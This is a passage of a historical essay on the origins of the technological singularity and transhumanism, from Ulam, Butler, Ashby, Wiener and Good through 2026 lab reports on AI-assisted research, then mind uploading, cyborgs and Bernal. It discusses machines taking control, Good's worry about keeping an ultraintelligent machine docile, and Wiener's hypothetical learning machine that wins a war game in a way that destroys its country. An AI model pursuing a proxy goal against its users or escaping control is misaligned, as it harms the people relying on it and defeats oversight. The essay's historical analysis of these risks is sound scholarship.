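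Kurzweil (2005) was less careful in *The Singularity Is Near*. He dropped Ulam's opening words about a conversation, shortened the rest, and put it in quotation marks as something von Neumann "was quoted as saying" in the 1950s. His main text does not name Ulam there. He then credited von Neumann with observing that human progress is exponential. Ulam had mentioned acceleration but no particular growth law, and an exponential curve has no singularity at any finite date.

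A *Forbes* article later attributed the sentence to von Neumann himself and dated it to 1958. Robert Smith corrected this on his website in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, pointing out that von Neumann had died in 1957 and that the words were Ulam's.

### Was von Neumann the first?

Writers had applied the word "singularity" to human life long before 1958. In a talk at Cambridge in February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell discussed a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and a "little word which sets the world a fighting". He argued in *Essay on Determinism and Free Will* that at such singular points a cause too small to notice can have enormous effects, so prediction is impossible without perfect data. He thought that human beings had more of these points than any lower organism.

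Maxwell had therefore used a mathematical term for unpredictability in human affairs 85 years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appeared. But his singular points occurred throughout ordinary life and had nothing to do with accelerating technology. In 1954, Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "terminal singularity" of the human species, but he meant the convergence of minds. Ulam mentions neither man in connection with the phrase, and the resemblance alone does not show that he or von Neumann had read them.

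The idea behind the word also predates von Neumann. Half a century earlier, Henry Adams had described accelerating technology that would carry thought to its limit. On this evidence, von Neumann did not propose an intelligence explosion, since neither Ulam's sentence nor the *Fortune* essay mentions machines that design better machines. He may have had something like Vinge's prediction horizon in mind, but only if "essential singularity" had its technical meaning and the thought was his.

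Ulam's obituary of von Neumann is the earliest known text that describes accelerating technology as approaching a singularity, which is a good reason to begin a history of the word there. Ulam connected the idea with one of von Neumann's conversations, but only Ulam certainly used the phrase. The obituary is not enough evidence to call von Neumann the first to propose the singularity.

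## Arguments from the theory of machines: Turing, Ashby, Wiener and Good

The idea of machines that make better machines had been in print for almost a century when Ulam wrote his obituary of von Neumann, which did not mention it. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He described machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, and asked what would succeed humanity as the ruler of the Earth. He answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

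Butler based his argument on how much faster machines had developed than plants and animals. In a comparatively short time, machinery had advanced from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*. People were also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which he thought would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He expected humans to end up as well-treated domestic animals, because machines would need people to fuel and repair them and to build new ones. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

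It isn't clear how much of this Butler meant. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin's theory or criticizing it. Two years later he described machines as extra limbs of the human body rather than as rivals. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he answered the objection that no machine gives birth to another by arguing that machines breed collectively, since other machines had helped to make nearly all of those in use. But human engineers still chose which variations to keep, and Butler himself had said that usefulness to people played the same role among machines as natural selection does among animals.

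In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 talk to the '51 Society in Manchester, Alan Turing supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected them to overtake us before long, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. Citing Butler's *Erewhon*, he said we should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not argue in this passage that the machines would design their successors.

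### Machines that build more than themselves

Von Neumann argued in a lecture in Pasadena in 1948 that a machine above a certain threshold of complexity can build another as complex as itself, or more so. Below that threshold, a machine can build only things simpler than itself, as a lathe does when it cuts screws. If this limit applied to all machines, each generation built by machines would be simpler than the last, and the machine successors Butler imagined would soon die out. Von Neumann died before finishing the full theory, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* for publication in 1966.

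Von Neumann imagined a machine in a store of spare parts. It has a builder, which reads a coded description and assembles whatever is described, and a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine. If the description is of the machine itself, the result is a duplicate that can also reproduce. Without the copier, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on for ever.

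Suppose someone adds a drill to the description. The machine, which has no drill, then builds a more complicated machine that has one, and the new machine passes the drill on to its own offspring.

This removed an objection in principle, but a machine with more parts is not necessarily a better thinker. Someone also has to write the longer description. Copying errors could lengthen it by chance, as mutations alter genes, but most errors would do damage. The theory shows that a machine can build a superior design once it has one, but not how the machine would find that design. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list von Neumann's book among the earlier discussions of whether human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion.

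### Intelligence as selection

W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist who had visited the Macy conferences in 1952, had an answer to that problem. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, began with the limits of human ability. Tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so there was no point in waiting for a genius to sort out the economy. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real gain in strength came when engineers such as James Watt learned to use power from nature. A modern workman might control a thousand horsepower, ten thousand times what his muscles supply. An intelligence amplifier of the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would give its user an IQ of a million. (IQ scores rank people against one another, so nobody could say what a score of a million would mean.)

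Ashby then argued that producing ideas is easy. A child doodling at random could write the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each is chosen from 50 possibilities, about 73 binary digits can encode it. Air molecules turn left or right when they collide, and if each turn counts as a digit, every cubic centimetre of air produces the code for the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false versions, so Ashby treated intelligence, for his purposes, as the power to select.

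Ashby argued that a machine can select more than its designer has made it select. He compared critics who might object to medieval engineers, who could have argued in the same way that no machine will ever give out more work than a man puts in. That is true of a lever, which multiplies force but not work. But a stoker uses only a little energy to shovel coal into a furnace, where the coal releases a great deal more. The designer of an amplifier should likewise use a small act of selection to set off a larger one.

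Suppose a device has five parts, with four options for each. That allows 4⁵, or 1,024, possible designs, of which one works. The designer chooses one of four possible tests of success, a selection of two bits. The machine then tries designs at random until one passes. It has picked one design out of 1,024, a selection of ten bits, and the designer never needed to know which design it would be.

Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its own settings, drawing on about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. It stopped when it found a combination that produced the stability Ashby had specified.

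The difficulty is that the search can take too long. In the small example, a machine may need 1,024 trials if it has to test whole designs, but at most 20 if it can test each part separately. Ashby gave a larger case with 1,000 parts and 100 options for each. Testing whole combinations at one a second would take about 10^1,992 years, and testing a trillion a second would hardly help. Testing each part separately, at one option a second, would take a little over a day.

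Ashby thought real problems were nearer the easy end of the range of difficulty. Social and economic systems often divide into parts that can be treated separately, small changes usually have small effects, and past experience rules out much of the search. Searching in a model also helps. Astronomers found Neptune within months by calculating where it should be, whereas sweeping the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. These are good reasons for hope about some problems, but he admitted that nobody had yet adequately explored how far social systems divide into separate parts.

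The extra selection also requires a source of information. In one of Ashby's examples, he decides which of two plumbers to telephone, a one-bit choice, and his secretary finds the number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The secretary can do this because somebody has already compiled the directory. In the example of the five-part device, the information comes from trials that show whether each design works. A machine can therefore outdo its designer if it can run more tests than the designer could and use the results, but it cannot do so by reasoning without any information.

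### The purpose put into the machine

Ashby imagined asking a machine for a stable society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. A machine that could change real conditions until it met all three targets might conscript the unemployed and lock up anyone who looked violent, since nothing in the request rules out these methods.

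Norbert Wiener worried about this kind of danger. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His best evidence was a program that played draughts (checkers). It compared games it had won with games it had lost, and adjusted the weight it gave to features of a position, such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

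Wiener argued that people might not understand such machines soon enough, though he did not claim that they could never understand them. Human control is a form of feedback, which requires timely information. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because his nerves do not carry signals about the position of his legs. Similarly, people in charge of a very fast machine may be able to switch it off but not know that they should. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

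The machine in that story did exactly what it was told. Wiener gave a more serious example, a learning machine trained on war games to decide when to press the nuclear button. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. He compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

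Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting machines to be both intelligent and obedient. He compared them to slaves, whose owners wanted the same two qualities, and wrote that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he suggested, must often have run the affairs of his Roman master.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the draughts program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from those by rules the programmer set. In later comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, an earlier and calmer Wiener paper, he wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

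Samuel was right that his program had no wish to dominate anyone, but Wiener's argument does not require a machine to have a will. Wiener's bottle factory has none, and its owner is still ruined. The subsidiary intentions that Samuel conceded are enough, because a programmer who specifies the goal and the rules may not foresee their consequences, just as Samuel could not foresee the moves that beat him.

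Wiener extended the warning in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he also discussed machines that reproduce themselves and criticized people who worship gadgets because a machine relieves them of responsibility. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was essentially "intellectual laziness". He feared that people would stop thinking hard about what they were asking for.

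### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, described the intelligence explosion well before the paper that made it famous. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result would be Utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

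Good also thought the change might be abrupt. He suspected that an artificial brain would be of little use until it approached a critical size, so the world might go quickly from having no very good machines to having many superb ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

Good next imagined machines that advised governments, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a human baby would cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good argued that there should eventually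 be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join into a single machine. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote. He did not explain why machines built by rivals would agree so easily.

He gave 1978 as the date for all this but acknowledged that it was a guess. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit, because a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize, just as companies and countries can grow too large. He thought such a limit was unlikely, and added that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

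### The 1965 paper

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

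Later writers, including Vinge, built on this passage, but those who quote it sometimes leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The condition deserves more attention than Good gave it, because people can trust the machine's advice only if it is already under control. Good did not say how to make the machine docile.

Good was more interested in whether anyone would pay for the machine. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had said on television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this estimate, though his argument relies heavily on it. His example of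 the baby Newton suggests his reasoning. A genius's brain is hardly bigger than anyone else's, so great differences in ability may come from small differences in construction. That may be true among humans but not beyond the human range.

Good valued an ultraintelligent machine using the economist John Maynard Keynes as a unit. Another writer had put Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times that, or a "megakeynes". Simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost $100 billion. Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, about £100 million, before seeing a machine that worked. For a prize of a megakeynes, a gamble of that size would pay even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

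However, Good also said he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because humanity might become redundant. If the machine might be worth plus or minus a megakeynes, the cost of building it matters far less than which outcome is more likely.

Most of Good's paper is about brains. He started from the theory of Donald Hebb, the psychologist whose rule Heylighen later applied to web links. Hebb proposed that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that stays active together for about half a second. Good added that when an assembly tires, it breaks up into subassemblies, which stay active for about ten seconds. He thought that two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, and that the meaning of a sentence lies largely in the subassemblies it leaves active.

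He thought meaning had evolved because it saves space. Suppose each fact can be worded in a hundred ways. A brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links to connect two facts, one for each pair of wordings, while a brain that stored meanings would need one.

From this Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a vast artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel. It would learn language from rewards and corrections, as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. He imagined the artificial neurons communicating by tiny radio transmitters. He was wrong about the radios, but today's leading AI companies do build large neural networks that learn language by training, without a complete theory of meaning. This was a good forecast about the first machine, and it does not depend on an intelligence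 explosion. Good declined to guess how the later machines would work, since machines would design them.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind. James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), quotes an unpublished autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good, writing of himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. He had already named extermination as a possible outcome in his first lecture, but he now suspected it was the likelier one.

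### Does each step get easier or harder?

Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof". The argument's first step comes close to being a proof. If people build an ultraintelligent machine that is far better at design than they are, it should be able to produce a better machine. But Good compared the machine with any one man, and building it would take many people. A machine could outthink every individual engineer alive and still not match what thousands of them achieve together over decades. To match them, it would need to run in many copies or very fast.

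The later steps need an assumption that Good left out. Suppose, as Solomonoff did, that machines do all the research, each new machine works twice as fast as the last, and the first doubling takes 24 months. What happens next depends on how much more work each doubling requires than the one before:

| Work needed for each doubling | Time for the first four doublings (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
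| The same as the last | 24, 12, 6, 3 | Explosion within 4 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 24, 18, 13.5, 10 | Explosion within 8 years |
| Twice the last | 24, 24, 24, 24 | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times the last | 24, 36, 54, 81 | Slowdown |

So design can get harder at every step and still produce an explosion, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the speed of research. (Ord's minimum time for each round would still rule out a literal infinity.)

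Ashby's arithmetic shows how quickly design could become harder as parts are added. If the parts all interact, a machine a thousand times faster than the last can handle only about five more parts in the same time, when each part has four options. If it can test the parts separately, it can handle a thousand times as many. When Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumed that designing minds is a problem of the easier kind, or not too far from it.

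Computer chips provide some evidence. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, the number of researchers needed rose by roughly 15% each time, well under the limit in the table. But research did not speed up as the model assumes. Chips became about a million times denser and engineers used them to design the next ones, yet research did not become anything like a million times faster, and the industry had to keep hiring researchers.

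The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection along these lines in a debate with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that people have always used tools to make better tools, and that progress has come from many small innovations spread across the economy. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who developed the computer mouse as part of a plan to make his own team better at improving its tools. The tools were excellent, but the team did not get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence could make the economy grow much faster, but he doubted that a single machine or project would get far ahead on its own.

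Yudkowsky replied that in all these cases the tools improved but the minds using them did not. Engelbart's engineers had the same brains before and after the mouse. Once the researchers are programs, he argued, an improvement in the research also improves the researcher, and human ability no longer limits progress. This answers the evidence from chips fairly well, since it explains why faster hardware did so little to speed up design. It answers Hanson's main point less well, because a better mind would still have to wait for experiments, factories and other people's discoveries. How much those would slow it down is an empirical question.

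### What the laboratories reported in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on the first part of Good's loop, machines that help to design machines. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic (September 2026) had estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based that estimate on ratings by its own models.

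*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that in October OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These are large changes for a few months, but code and completed tasks are inputs to research, so a laboratory with 45 times as much code has not necessarily made 45 times as much progress. The work that machines do not do limits how much research can speed up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, machines would have to do 90% of the work instantly.

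METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures something closer to ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with its March 2025 estimate of about seven months. Good's argument predicts that the doubling time will shorten. But companies were also spending far more on chips and staff, which would be expected to have the same effect, and METR's measure does not separate the two causes.

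In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Those are failures of selection in Ashby's sense, and as long as they last, people will have to do much of the selecting.

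## Minds as patterns, bodies as control systems: what transhumanists took from cybernetics

Good and Ashby asked what machines might become, but cybernetics also included ideas about what people are. Two of these reappear in transhumanist writing. The first is that a person is a pattern of information that someone could in principle copy or send, which leads towards the idea of leaving the body behind. The second is that a body is a set of control systems, which engineers could rebuild by extending or replacing them.

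### A man sent by telegraph

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular book on cybernetics, Wiener (1950) described how feedback holds the body's temperature, oxygen and salt near fixed levels, a process called homeostasis. People notice a change of one degree Fahrenheit in their temperature, and a change of ten will almost certainly kill them. Meanwhile, the body constantly replaces its material, as food becomes flesh and old flesh leaves. Wiener inferred that a person's identity cannot lie in the matter, and wrote that we are "not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves".

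A pattern can be sent as a message, as radio sends patterns of sound. Wiener therefore imagined an instrument that would read the pattern of a whole human body, including the brain and its memories, and a receiver that would rebuild it from other matter. He thought travel by telegraph was not absurd in principle, but he saw enormous practical difficulties. One was the amount of information, since the genes in a single germ cell must carry at least as much as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Another was that the scanning probe would destroy tissue as it passed through every part of the body, and the rest of the body would have to slow down so much in the meantime that most of it would die.

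Wiener accepted an odd consequence of this view. He saw "no inconsistency" in a person dividing into two people with the same past, just as engineers can copy the contents of one computing machine onto another and the two then run in parallel until their experiences differ. Identical twins already form this way before birth. He also mentioned a patient of the Harvard doctor Morton Prince in whom several personalities seemed to take turns.

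Wiener said he raised the idea of telegraphing a person to show that sending information can replace sending matter, not to write science fiction. An architect in Europe, for example, could supervise a building in America by faxing plans and photographs back and forth. Wiener did not propose the telegraph as a way to escape death. He compared the individuality of the body to that of a flame rather than a stone, which suggests that the body's pattern can be passed on but can also end.

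### Minsky on copying a brain

Marvin Minsky began his career close to cybernetics. His Princeton dissertation in the 1950s analysed a learning machine meant to simulate the brain's network of neurons, according to Discover. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) explained why surgeons could never transplant a brain as they transplant a heart. A heart is only a pump, but a patient who received a new brain would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity", so the replacement would have to be a copy of the original.

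Minsky thought the copy could leave out a great deal because living systems have evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside their smaller parts. An engineer would only need to reproduce each part's important effects on the others. He wrote that we would eventually find ways to replace every part of the body and brain, and in doing so would be "making ourselves into machines".

The size of the copy would depend on what counts as the pattern. Minsky cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who reviewed experiments on memory and found that people retain no more than about two bits a second. At that rate, twelve hours a day for a hundred years comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. But the brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, and recording even one bit for each would take about 30,000 times as much storage. A 1950s telex line, at 50 bits a second,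 would have needed two years to send the memories and more than 60,000 years to send the synapse data. A machine that held all of someone's memories but used them differently might not be the same person, and neither Wiener nor Minsky said how much difference would make it someone else.

### Moravec's operation

Minsky credited the idea of machines as our "mind-children" to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec described the copying of a mind step by step in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, gives the operation as follows:

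1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain.
2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that simulates that layer.
3. The surgeon compares the program's signals with those of the living tissue and adjusts it until they nearly match.
4. The patient presses a button that lets the simulation drive the neighbouring neurons in place of the tissue, and should notice no difference.
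5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer.

Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

This procedure avoids Wiener's problem with scanning, because a working substitute takes over from each layer before the surgeon destroys it. The button is less of a safeguard than it looks, because if the simulation sends the right signals to the parts of the brain that control speech, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whether or not anything has. The operation might also be slow. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes another version, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. At one clump a second, replacing all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 27 years.

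Moravec knew that many people would say the operation killed the person and produced only a copy. He called their view body identity and his own pattern identity. He compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which is still one message however many books print it. He argued that if a machine makes two copies of someone and one is destroyed at once, nothing is lost, because everything that person might have thought or done is still possible. But if both copies live separately for a year, he thought destroying either one would be murder. He called the fear of death "an evolutionary hangover" in someone who has a recent backup.

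Moravec's own forecast is a problem for his pattern-identity argument. He expected uploaded minds to think a thousand times faster, rewrite themselves, and trade memories until each one remembered mostly other people's experiences. In *Uploading*, Filiss quotes Moravec's 1993 remark that the minds of that future could in no sense be considered human, and takes it as the end of pattern identity. Moravec could answer that ordinary people also change, and pick up skills and attitudes from one another throughout their lives. But they keep most of their own memories. If a person is a pattern, breaking up the pattern and sharing out the pieces ends the person, even if every piece survives.

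Moravec's transmitter closely resembles Wiener's telegraph, but he introduced it as a science-fiction device modelled on the fax machine. In *After Life* he mentioned cybernetics as one label for research that imitates nervous systems, and thought its artificial nerve nets worked best for the kind of learning a slug can do. On this evidence, Moravec's idea resembles Wiener's, but he did not acknowledge Wiener.

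### The cyborg

Manfred Clynes, who designed instruments for physiologists, and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline worked together at Rockland State Hospital in New York. *Cyborgs and space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) proposed altering astronauts to suit space instead of sealing them in a cabin with a supply of air. They compared an astronaut in a cabin to a fish that brings a little water along to live on land. A fish that was also a master engineer and cyberneticist, they wrote, would design an instrument for breathing air.

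They called the altered astronaut a cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", and defined it as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". This means a body with added external parts that work with it as one self-regulating system, without the person having to think about it. They wrote that an astronaut who must keep making adjustments to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". The cyborg's devices would make those adjustments automatically, leaving him "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

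One of the first cyborgs was a 220-gram rat with a small pump under its skin. The pump worked by osmotic pressure and could release as little as a hundredth of a millilitre of a drug each day for 200 days. An earlier model of the pump weighed 15 grams, which for a rat that size is like a five-kilogram implant in a man.

The rat barely meets the definition just given. Its pump injected at a set rate and measured nothing, so it had no feedback. Clynes and Kline knew this, and described a device that would sense blood pressure, compare it with a reference value, and adjust the dose of a drug according to the difference. If the reference were 120 and the reading 135, the device would release a drug to widen the blood vessels until the reading came down. They admitted that someone would first have to find out what blood pressure is best in space. The closest device in ordinary use today is probably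 the insulin pump that sets its own dose from a glucose sensor.

Their other suggestions ranged from the nearly practical to the fanciful. A radiation sensor could trigger injections of protective drugs. Cooling the body into something like hibernation would reduce the ten pounds of food, fluid and oxygen that an astronaut uses each day. A fuel cell that split carbon dioxide could replace the lungs. They also worried that an astronaut who became psychotic might refuse medication, so they wanted a companion or controllers on Earth to be able to trigger an injection remotely. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of freedom, because an implant that saves people from monitoring their bodies also lets whoever sets its reference value make decisions for them.

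Clynes and Kline opened by saying that space travel invites man to take an active part in "his own biological evolution". Huxley had written something similar three years earlier. The idea caught on, and in 1971 the writer David Rorvik popularized the cyborg as the start of a "new era of participant evolution", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* (2025).

### What the transhumanists acknowledged

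The American artist Natasha Vita-More acknowledges cybernetics most clearly. In *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, Vita-More (1983) writes, citing Wiener, that the technology for transhuman transformation "emerges from cybernetics". She also calls transhumanists "the neo-cyberneticists". Her reference lists several pages of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, including 95 and 103. In the second edition, Wiener introduces the organism as a message on page 95 and defends the idea of travel by telegraph on page 103.

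Vita-More revised the manifesto in 1998, 2008 and 2020. The part that cites Wiener also cites work from 2009, so it was written long after the movement began. The line about neo-cyberneticists could come from either version of a statement dated both 1983 and 1998.

She would "rather be a transhuman than a cyborg" because she sees the cyborg as an endpoint, designed for space, that does nothing about ageing, while the transhuman keeps changing. Her description of the cyborg is mostly fair to Clynes and Kline, who wrote of voyages that might last several thousand years but did not say how anyone would live that long.

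The evidence of a link to cybernetics is thinner for two older figures, Robert Ettinger and FM-2030. Ettinger was the American physics teacher who launched cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, was a futurist who taught a course called "New Concepts of the Human" in New York in 1966. In a note on the history of the word "transhuman", Vita-More credits FM-2030 with outlining an evolutionary transhuman future and Ettinger with referring to transhumans in *Man into Superman* (1972), but she does not connect either man with cybernetics. She does take a definition of the transhuman from D. S. Halacy's 1965 book about cyborgs, so the words "transhuman" and "cyborg" were already appearing together in the 1960s.

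Cryonics depends on a version of the pattern idea, though not quite Wiener's. Wiener compared a person to both a flame and a message. In a frozen body, the processes that sustained life have stopped, so if a person is like a flame, the person is gone. Anyone who expects to be revived has to think of a person as more like a written message, which still exists when nobody is reading it. FM-2030, who took his name from the year in which he hoped to turn 100, died in 2000, and his body is in cryonic storage.

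According to Critical Posthumanism, FM-2030 influenced Vita-More and her husband, Max More, the philosopher at the centre of the Extropians. More himself traced his ideas to other sources. Replying to the philosopher Don Ihde, he said he had coined the modern sense of "transhumanism" independently in 1990, and he suggested a new calendar beginning with Francis Bacon's 1620 work on scientific method, *Novum Organum*. In a 1994 article he described life as a drive towards ever higher levels of order. This sounds like Wiener, but More was quoting Nietzsche. *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology* (Bendle, 2002) discusses that article and quotes a transhumanist guide on the hope of living "as information patterns" on fast computer networks.

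That idea probably reached the movement through Moravec. The Extropians' magazine ran articles on uploading in 1992, 1993 and 1994, including one by him.

### What Haldane and Bernal had already imagined

People had thought of rebuilding human beings before 1948, which makes all this weaker evidence of a debt to cybernetics. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane discussed the idea in a lecture at Cambridge in February 1923, which he expanded into a book, *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*. In it he quotes an imaginary student of the next century, who reports that scientists grew the first child outside the womb in 1951 and that fewer than 30% of English children are now born of woman. In the student's account, only a few superior people become parents, and each generation has better musicians and fewer thieves. Haldane imagined election posters that promised voters "a prehensile tail for your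 great-grandchildren". He also hoped that people would learn to control their passions through their glands. He raised the objection that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches, and replied that new powers had often forced people to improve their morals.

The physicist J. D. Bernal thought Haldane's methods were too slow and too limited by flesh and blood. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he imagined that everyone would have between 60 and 120 years of ordinary life to spend on dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder of fluid, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to instruments such as telescopes and radio receivers. Bernal wrote that an experimenter had already kept a dog's brain alive, and that this was three-quarters of the way to doing the same with a human.

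Bernal went further, reasoning that because nerve signals are electrical, a surgeon who could connect a nerve to a machine could also connect one brain to another, by wire or radio. The joined brains would form a compound mind. Its older members would pass their memories into a common stock before they died, so the whole would be practically immortal. Synthetic parts would gradually replace brain cells without breaking "the continuity of consciousness". He gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening.

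| Later idea | Already in Haldane or Bernal | What cybernetics added |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the body | Breeding, glands and surgery | A feedback loop with a sensor and a reference value |
| Fitting people for space | Bernal's mechanized people | Little beyond that loop |
| Replacing the brain piece by piece | Bernal's synthetic cells | Little |
| Outliving the body | Memories kept in a compound mind | A person as a message that others can copy, store or send |

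Cybernetics supplied a way to measure information and a general account of self-regulation, which turned Bernal's "automatic contrivance" for feeding the brain into something an engineer could begin to design. It did not supply the ambition or most of the images. The new idea was duplication. Bernal's minds could spread out and merge, but he did not describe anyone making a second copy of one, whereas Wiener's idea of sending a man by telegraph allowed two copies of the same man to arrive.

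Bernal also saw a danger that Moravec's patient does not face. He wrote that the human mind evolved with the body, so even a perfect operation would have far-reaching, unpredictable effects on the mind that might wreck the whole organism.

Bernal's ideas could also reach later readers through science fiction, without passing through cybernetics. The novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in *Star Maker* (1937), and science fiction writers went on using Bernal's book for decades, as SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* (2022) describes. A reader who finds linked brains in a transhumanist text of the 1990s therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the writer took the idea from Wiener or from a novel.

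### Did information lose its body?

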